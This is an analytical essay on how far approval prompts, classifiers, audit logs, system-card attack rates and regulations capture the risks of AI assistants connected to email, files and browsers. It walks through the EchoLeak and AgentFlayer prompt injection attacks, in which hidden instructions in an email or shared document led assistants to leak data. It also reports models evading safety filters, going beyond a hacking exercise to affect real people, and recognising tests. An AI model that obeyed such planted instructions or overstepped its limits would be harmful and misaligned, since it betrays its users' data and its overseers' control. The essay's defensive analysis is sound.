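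The second group chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Not all of these actions were harmful. One was a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which most people in every group allowed. Yan also added extra participants to the second group after the initial random assignment. Even so, an administrator who selects "Always ask" for a whole company makes the same choice, because the setting leaves every decision to an employee who will make it later and possibly in a hurry. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so employees' sense of control is not evidence that the prompts work.

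The effect on the overall risk is easy to calculate. If p is the chance that a hostile email makes the assistant attempt something harmful, and c is the share of harmful attempts that the reviewer stops, the remaining chance is:

p × (1 − c)

| Reviewer | Share of harmful attempts stopped | Remaining chance, if p is 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | 13.6% | About 1 in 1,160 |
| Volunteers with a short description | 45% | About 1 in 1,820 |
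| Anthropic's automated check | 89% | About 1 in 9,100 |

These shares come from different tasks, so they indicate only the rough size of the effect. At 1,000 hostile emails a year, the first reviewer would reduce the average number of successful attacks from one to 0.86. A prompt that people mostly click through therefore does little to make an unsafe connector safe, and the customer still needs to know p.

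The automated check, a separate classifier (a sorting program) that reviews Claude Code's actions in auto mode, did much better. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that the testers had approved. Combining it with the testers' decisions would have stopped only six more. But an attack subtle enough to mislead the assistant may also get past the classifier, so 89% could be too high for prompt injection.

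Anthropic also published results from outside testers. In a test by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, the classifier's miss rate on deliberately difficult attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Without auto mode, the attacks succeeded against the same models only 0.09% of the time on average, so this test shows more about the models than about the control. The attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 5.83% of the time with Codex's automatic review and 19.03% without it. Customers can use those figures to see how much a setting changes the result.

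Anthropic has an interest in showing that people are poor reviewers, because customers get more from an agent that doesn't stop to ask. But it reports how it ran the experiment and gives the counts, so readers can check and dispute them. Its pages on connectors and Cowork lack such measurements, and Anthropic says its data are specific to Claude Code. In October it nevertheless announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. A Team customer with a mailbox connector would want the same measurements for email.

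### Cowork's missing logs

Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview on January 12, 2026. By February, it was warning business customers that Cowork's activity did not appear in audit logs, data exports or the Compliance API, the interface compliance staff use to retrieve records. It told companies that needed audit trails not to "enable Cowork for regulated workloads."

Syracuse University followed that advice and turned Cowork off for everyone, as it explained in February in *Claude Cowork*. It called the missing logs its most critical concern, because without them it could not see which files Cowork opened or investigate an incident. It was also worried about prompt injection, accidental file deletion and being unable to enable Cowork for only some employees.

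The warning was still in place on March 31, according to an archived copy of Anthropic's help page. On April 9, Anthropic made Cowork generally available on all paid plans and let Enterprise customers limit it to specific groups. It also expanded a stream of activity events that customers could send to their own security software. The events covered connector calls, the files Cowork read or changed, and whether a person or an automatic setting had approved each action. But Anthropic said the stream did not replace audit logging, and notes that it exports nothing until an administrator sets it up.

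By August 11, Anthropic had announced that the Compliance API covered Cowork in beta for Enterprise customers. In *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code*, Anthropic says this "closes a gap". The coverage came about seven months after Cowork's first preview and four months after its general release. Enterprise administrators can now retrieve the prompts, responses and tool activity from each session, but they still can't centrally delete sessions stored on employees' computers.

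The documentation worked well here. Anthropic stated the problem and told affected customers what to do, and at least one acted on it. But a missing log is an unusually simple hazard, because the log either exists or doesn't, and a customer can avoid the problem by keeping the feature off. Syracuse had no figure for how often Cowork deleted the wrong file, so it could not judge that risk in the same way.

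Logs don't guarantee that anyone will spot an attack. OpenAI aims to deliver 99% of log entries within 30 minutes, but an email sent in an attack would arrive well before then. Each entry records the employee, the app and the content of the request. It would still list the employee if a hidden instruction caused the request, and none of the documented fields shows where the instruction came from. An investigator could use the conversation number to find the chat and perhaps the hostile document, but would first need a reason to look. OpenAI keeps the log files for only 30 days, so a customer who needs them for longer has to copy them elsewhere.

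In July 2026, OpenAI told administrators that it logged all app calls. It now says that coverage depends on the app, the product and the workspace's configuration, and advises customers to check what is logged before relying on the logs. ChatGPT Business customers can't use this logging platform, even though their apps are on by default.

### EchoLeak and AgentFlayer

In 2025, researchers demonstrated two attacks that show how well these controls work against hidden instructions. EchoLeak targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot through an email, and AgentFlayer targeted ChatGPT through a shared document. Neither attack required the victim to approve anything.

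Aim Security reported EchoLeak to Microsoft in January 2025. Microsoft released a first fix in April, but new problems appeared in May, and the process took five months, according to The Decoder. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and said no customers had been affected.

The access limits in Microsoft's security guidance did not prevent EchoLeak, because an employee's own data can include sensitive material, as heise's *Critical vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot shows risk of AI agents* points out. An approval prompt would not have helped either, because the victim never took part in the attack. A company could have limited the damage by giving employees access to fewer files, or avoided it by not using Copilot.

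Windows Central reported that Copilot's default configuration had left users exposed, so a different configuration might have protected some of them. But the researchers delayed public disclosure while Microsoft worked on the fix, so customers had no particular reason to change anything during those months. Such secrecy is normal and usually sensible, but it means administrators can't respond to the most serious flaws until the vendor has fixed them.

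Microsoft first tried to contain EchoLeak by blocking its pathways in the affected apps, according to TechSpot's *Microsoft fixes first known zero-click attack on an AI agent*. The attempt failed because the AI behaved unpredictably and there were too many possible routes. A customer who writes parameter constraints one tool at a time faces the same difficulty with much less knowledge of the product. Microsoft eventually fixed the flaw on its own servers, with no action needed from customers.

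In the AgentFlayer attack, which became public in August 2025, researchers at the security company Zenity showed that a shared document could make ChatGPT take data from the recipient's Google Drive, according to The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data*. In the demonstration, ChatGPT searched for API keys, which are passwords that programs use to access other services. The OECD's public monitor of AI incidents records the case in *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025).

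OpenAI had published evidence of this kind of failure a month earlier, in the system card for ChatGPT agent. About a third of the test attacks that tried to make the agent fetch and leak data succeeded. The card covered a different product, so a customer could not have used it to predict AgentFlayer's success rate. But someone who read it would have known that combining hostile text with connected data was a serious problem.

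AgentFlayer depended on the connector, so turning it off would have stopped the attack. A read-only setting would not have helped, because ChatGPT only had to read the files and the data did not leave through Google Drive's write actions. A rule about email recipients would also have failed, because the data did not leave by email. Blocking particular drives would have protected the keys stored in them. "Always ask" might have worked, but a victim already using ChatGPT with Google Drive could easily have approved a request to search it.

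OpenAI has since added defenses against the attack, according to TechSpot. In its app whitepaper, OpenAI mentions AgentFlayer and writes that monitors and other tools can mitigate such prompts, but it doesn't say how often they succeed. Parameter constraints first appeared in the whitepaper ten months after the attack became public. For both attacks, the decisive repairs were in the vendor's own systems. Customers can't see or test those repairs separately, so an administrator needs the vendor's test results to know whether a similar attack would work today.

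### Consumers without an administrator

People with personal accounts have many of the same features as employees but no administrator to restrict them, and they sometimes have more freedom. ChatGPT can offer "Always allow" for an app connected to an eligible personal account, which lets supported actions run without repeated prompts. OpenAI doesn't offer this option to members of managed workspaces. Users of the ChatGPT desktop app can also turn on "Full access". OpenAI warns that this lets ChatGPT edit any file on the computer and run commands without approval, and that it significantly increases the risk of data loss and leaks.

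The stakes can be as high for personal accounts as for work accounts. OpenAI lets eligible adults with US accounts use plugins for financial transactions, and warns that an approval or a message from ChatGPT doesn't prove that the transaction went through. Since November 2026, Anthropic has let US subscribers on its Pro, Max and Ultra plans link bank, credit card and investment accounts so that Claude can answer questions about their money. As of August 2026, Claude's memory was also on by default for individual users.

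Consumers can decline to connect an app, choose a stricter setting or disconnect an account. But OpenAI designed parameter constraints for Enterprise administrators and limits its compliance logs to eligible Enterprise and Edu workspaces. A person who connects a family mailbox and a brokerage account has to choose the settings and review every prompt alone. If something goes wrong, the main records are the chat history and whatever the email provider and broker have kept.

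## Whether a model's safety report covers features added later

Consumers and administrators can't easily measure how often an assistant follows malicious instructions in an email, but the developer may have measured this before releasing the model. Anthropic's system cards include such rates, while its help pages on connectors and Cowork do not. If the rates still hold after the model is given a new connector or browser, a separate report on that feature would add little.

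### Tracing two attack rates

Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* (2026), a guide for companies that use the agent, lists prompt injection success rates before safeguards of 3.8% for Claude Opus 5 and 17.6% for the older Opus 4.5. The figures come from Anthropic's August 2026 announcement of a browser extension, *Claude in Chrome is generally available*, not from a system card. The extension lets Claude read web pages and act on them with the user's existing logins.

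Anthropic had just retired its previous browser test, which used software that tried known attack techniques and combined them. None of those attacks still worked on Opus 5 or two other recent models, even without extra safeguards. The new test uses stronger attacks from professional red-teamers. The two rates in Harmonic's guide are how often these stronger attacks succeeded when they reached the model.

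Anthropic also gives results with safeguards. Probes scan what Claude reads for hidden instructions, and a classifier compares each action Claude is about to take with the user's request. With both in place, no attack succeeded against Opus 5, and 0.3% succeeded against Claude Fable 5. The probes available in November 2025 had only reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 17.6% to 16.7%.

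On prompt injection, this announcement comes closer to a feature risk report than the customer documents do. Anthropic names the hazard, describes the defenses and measures their effect. It briefly justifies accepting the remaining risk by saying that it checked the successful attacks by hand and found them all to be low in severity. The announcement does not name a date or event that would prompt a new test, or cover misuse or the agent's own mistakes.

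A buyer who copies only the percentage could easily attach it to the wrong model or product, because similar figures elsewhere refer to different things. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, published in July, gives a browser attack rate before safeguards of 3.70% when the model reasons at length before acting and 4.30% when it doesn't. The small difference from 3.8% may arise because the announcement leaves out attacks the model never encountered. The card also gives a browser rate of 17.8% for Opus 4.8 without extended reasoning, while VentureBeat reports 17.8% for Opus 4.6 when it operated a graphical interface.

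### What one success means

The browser test in the July card has 129 simulated environments, each containing an attack that the model is certain to see on a page or in a screenshot. The attacker makes ten attempts in each environment. Software in the environment checks whether the attack worked, and Claude merely reading the hostile text doesn't count as a success. The rate counts every success equally, whether Claude forwards a whole mailbox or does something trivial.

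For each model, Anthropic reports the share of all attempts that succeeded and the number of environments in which at least one attempt succeeded. For Opus 5 with extended reasoning, about 48 of 1,290 attempts succeeded (3.70%), and those successes came from 11 of the 129 environments.

If every attempt had the same independent 3.7% chance of success, the share of environments with at least one success would be:

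1 − (1 − 0.037)^10 ≈ 31%

That is about 40 environments, almost four times as many as Anthropic found. The successes were therefore heavily clustered. Most attacks failed all ten times, while the few that worked did so about four times in ten. A customer therefore faces a few very effective attacks among many that are nearly harmless.

The same reasoning applies when no attack succeeds. If an event never occurs in n independent trials, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 1,290 attempts with full safeguards, which would put the limit at about 0.23%. But attempts in the same environment tend to have similar outcomes, so it is safer to count the 129 environments, which raises the limit to about 2.3%. The result is very good, but it is compatible with a weakness in one environment out of 50, and it applies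 only to attacks like those tested.

### One model, several rates

The July card contains similar tests for coding and for computer use, in which Claude clicks and types on a screen. In both, an attack program from the security company Gray Swan had 200 attempts at each scenario. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models using extended reasoning, without and with the extra safeguards.

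| Model | Coding | Computer use | Browser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.56%, then 0.18% | 0.54%, then 0.25% | 3.70%, then 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 7.03%, then 2.09% | 7.14%, then 5.11% | 31.5%, then 0.08% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.31%, then 0.09% | 2.25%, then 1.46% | 0.93%, then 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.45%, then 0.41% | 0.82%, then 0.46% | 29.7%, then 0% |

The safeguards were probes in the first two tests, and probes plus the action classifier in the browser test.

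The row for Mythos 5 is the best evidence in the card against relying on a general result for a new feature. Almost every attack failed when the model was coding, but nearly a third succeeded when it was using a browser. People wrote the browser attacks, while Gray Swan's program generated the coding ones, so the change of setting may not explain the whole difference. Even so, someone who knew only the coding result would have badly underestimated the browser risk. VentureBeat reported the same pattern for an earlier model, Opus 4.6. No attack succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but in a graphical interface the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt, or 57.1% with safeguards.

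The cards have less on connectors. In its September card for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports prompt injection tests in coding, computer use, browser use and tool use environments. Tool use is the closest to a mailbox connector, because in both cases the hostile text arrives in the output of other software.

The tool-use results come from a benchmark that Gray Swan built with the UK AI Security Institute, a US government center and several developers. Its scenarios involve serious, irreversible harm, such as leaking private data, deleting it or making an unintended payment. With up to 15 attempts at each scenario, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 0.0% of the time in tool use, 0.3% in coding and 4.1% in computer use. The tool-use result would reassure a company considering a mailbox connector, though the benchmark reuses attacks that worked on other models and does not let attackers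 adapt to this one.

Choosing another supplier can matter more than changing a setting. Across the whole benchmark, Fable 5.1's rate was 1.0%. The lowest rate for another company's model was 9.2%, for Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%. In the July card, which used an earlier version of the benchmark, the rate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 20.0%. These comparisons come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the results, but Gray Swan ran the September tests. It is unclear whether the other companies' models had safeguards switched on.

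OpenAI has tested connectors more directly. For its December 2025 system card on GPT-5.2, it inserted known attacks into simulated email connectors. OpenAI warned that these attacks came from the same collection it had used in training, so a good score did not show that the model could resist new ones.

A published rate can also change after a model's release. Anthropic gave Opus 5's coding rate as 0.56% in July, with successes in 13 of 40 scenarios, and as 2.68% in September, with successes in 27. Gray Swan had found an error in earlier runs labeled as having no extended reasoning, but that correction doesn't explain the rise because both figures are for runs with extended reasoning. A buyer who saved the July card would be using a figure almost five times too low by Anthropic's later measurement. The newer model, Fable 5.1, was no safer here, with a rate of 9.26% before probes and 2.05%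 with them.

### How the tests differ from the product

Anthropic ran the July browser test inside Cowork's own software, which makes it much more relevant to customers than a test of the bare model. But it tested only two conditions, one without extra safeguards and one with both probes and the action classifier. Anthropic says Cowork never runs in the first condition, because the probes are always on. The second matches automatic approval mode. Most new tasks on Claude Enterprise start in manual mode, where the probes are on but a person, rather than the classifier, reviews actions. The July card has no browser result for that combination.

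Customers can't safely guess the missing figure, because the effect of probes varies widely. Probes removed about two-thirds of the successful coding attacks on Opus 5, but older probes removed only about a twentieth of the browser attacks on Opus 4.5. The human reviewer may not help much either, as Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code testers showed. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic reports results with and without probes for each of its coding, computer use and browsing tests, which leaves customers less to guess.

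The September card is also more realistic because Anthropic ran the prompt injection tests, for the first time, on the two-model system that customers use. When a customer's request to Fable 5.1 sets off certain safety filters, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happened in about half of the benchmark's coding runs, but allowing the switch made almost no difference to the benchmark's attack rate.

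The July card mostly describes autonomous action and influence on users for the model outside any product. Anthropic looked for flattery, attempts to manipulate users' beliefs, and willingness to undermine safeguards. Its connector pages barely mention these risks, so the card fills a gap. However, Anthropic writes that it focused on the model "rather than specific product surfaces" such as Claude Code or Cowork, and not on changes in behavior caused by updates to those apps. The four environments for prompt injection don't include memory carried from one conversation to the next, so the attack rates don't cover planted memories.

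How often a model oversteps its instructions can also vary greatly with its access and safeguards. In Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use, Opus 5 tried to get around a safety filter or network restriction in fewer than 0.01% of responses, a rate comparable to that of Mythos 5. The UK AI Security Institute gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and with its cybersecurity safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organizations. The two rates use different units, since one run can include many responses, and few customers would set up anything like the exercise.

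A model may also behave differently because it recognizes that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) examines the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analyzed the model's internal activity and linked awareness of being tested to an actual choice in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behavior tests, up from 32% for Opus 5. The essay objects that Anthropic didn't estimate how much this changed the model's behavior, or in which direction. A company therefore can't tell how careful an agent would be in a real mailbox compared with the tests.

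The misuse tests err in the other direction, because Anthropic ran them without the extra safeguards it uses in production. One set of 112 harmful computer tasks includes surveillance and unauthorized data collection, which is close to the case of an employee who uses a connector to track a colleague. Opus 5 refused 93.75% of the tasks and Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, so Opus 5 would help with about one such task in 16 and Mythos 5.1 with one in seven. If a vendor changed only the model behind a connector, the risk of misuse could double. Opus 5.5, the successor to Opus 5, is another example. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that it refused malicious requests in coding and computer-use tests less often than any other model in the comparison.

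Product changes can also raise risk without changing the rate at which attacks succeed. In the two months after the July card, Harmonic Security recorded several changes to Claude's browser tools. A browser built into the desktop app appeared on August 26. On September 10, Anthropic turned both browser tools on by default for Enterprise customers who had not already disabled them. By mid-September, Claude blocked only adult and known pirate sites by default, while banking and investment sites required the user's permission. Anthropic says both tools have the same safeguards, so the chance that a given attack succeeds may not have changed. But more employees could encounter an attack, and a successful one could reach a bank account.

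Administrators are unlikely to find the attack rates through the help pages. Anthropic's safety page for Cowork doesn't mention a system card. It "strongly" advises against using either browser for tasks that involve sensitive information, while the August announcement uses the test results to justify releasing the extension widely. Both positions can be reasonable, because new attacks will appear and a bank login is worth protecting even from an unlikely attack. But a security team would have to read both documents to see that the warning stands even though the measured attack rate was zero for some models.

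Product details also affect tests in subjects far from email. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of a biology exercise for its newest model, in which teams had significant operational problems. Anthropic attributed these partly to "specific product surfaces and tool use" rather than to the model's ability. If a product can limit a model's performance in such an exercise, a better product could reveal abilities that the earlier test missed.

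### What obliges a developer to look again

In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, OpenAI commits to reassessing an existing model when a significant change in how it is deployed, such as the addition of significant new features, means that the earlier internal reports no longer reasonably apply. The commitment covers only three main kinds of risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI plans to publish its findings for major deployments but may shorten or redact them.

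Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model and, separately, a regular Risk Report on all its models at the time, according to its July card. It acknowledges that risks change as "deployment contexts expand", but adding a connector to an existing model doesn't require it to publish either document. The Risk Reports also cover only catastrophic harm. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned behavior is less likely to come from customers' use of its models than from Anthropic's own use. That may well be correct, but it doesn't help a customer who is worried about stolen email.

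The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring an update when a feature changes. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have done so. Signatories write a Model Report for the EU's AI Office on each model that could pose risks to society as a whole. They must update the report if they have reason to believe that something has seriously weakened their case for accepting those risks.

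The Code's examples include giving a model additional tools and materially changing how other systems integrate it. A developer that makes such a change deliberately must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the developer must also update the report at least every six months, with some exceptions.

The Code names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. The last could cover an assistant that uses its memory of a person to influence her, but developers may interpret it mainly as organized propaganda. Anthropic's compliance framework has two levels for manipulation, both defined around influence campaigns, though the higher one includes winning a person's trust and changing her beliefs without her noticing. To test for this,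 Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training and simulated people as targets. It called the result inconclusive because the test didn't show how real people would respond.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, since the law sets no threshold.

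The law defines catastrophic risk as a danger that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. The definition covers only certain causes, such as help with weapons of mass destruction or a model that escapes its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended in 2026, it largely follows California's approach to transparency reports, including the focus on new and substantially modified models. Neither law requires a new report just because a developer adds a product feature.

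### An existing model gains write access to email

Suppose an assistant can already search a user's mailbox, and its developer now lets it send, forward and delete messages. The developer doesn't retrain the model, but the assistant can now act on a hostile email as well as read it. Anthropic made part of this change in July 2026, when it let its Microsoft 365 connector send email.

| Rule | Does the change require a new or updated report? | Would the public see it? | Which risks must it cover? |
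|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Only if the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply | Findings for major deployments, possibly redacted | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic's policy | No, the change can wait for the next scheduled Risk Report | Yes, with redactions | Catastrophic risks |
| EU Code of Practice | Possibly, and if so before release | A summary, and only if it is needed to manage the risk | The Code's four named risks and any other risk to society that the developer identifies |
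| California's SB 53 | Probably not, because the model is unchanged | Yes, if a report is due | Catastrophic risks |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably not, for the same reason | Yes, if a report is due | Much the same as in California |

OpenAI would have to decide whether adding email makes its earlier conclusions outdated. An assistant that can send messages might help a criminal run a phishing campaign, which is relevant to cyberattacks. But the model could already write the messages, and criminals have other ways to send them, so OpenAI could reasonably conclude that its earlier reports still apply. The risk that concerns most customers, that an assistant will forward their invoices to a stranger, is not one of the three main categories.

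The EU Code gives the strongest grounds for an update, since write access is clearly an additional tool. A developer could still argue that write access doesn't seriously weaken the case for accepting risks to society as a whole. That argument would be fairly convincing for a small trial in which people approve every message, but much weaker for an unattended agent with access to millions of mailboxes, because one successful attack could spread from user to user by email. The developer makes this judgment first, but the AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on these models since August 2026.

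California's law might apply if the developer instead trained a new version of the model to handle email, because it would then have modified the model and not just the software around it. The AI Agent Index found few system cards for agents. One of them covers ChatGPT agent, which also ran on a new model. A developer that adds the same capability with a connector alone has less reason to publish a report, even if the user faces the same danger.

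Buyers might also learn little from an update under the EU Code, because the developer would send the full report to the AI Office and publish at most a summary. The summary could leave out details whose release might weaken safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. None of the five rules specifically requires a developer to publish how often a hostile email succeeds, how often the assistant deletes the wrong message, or whether it would help an employee harass a colleague.
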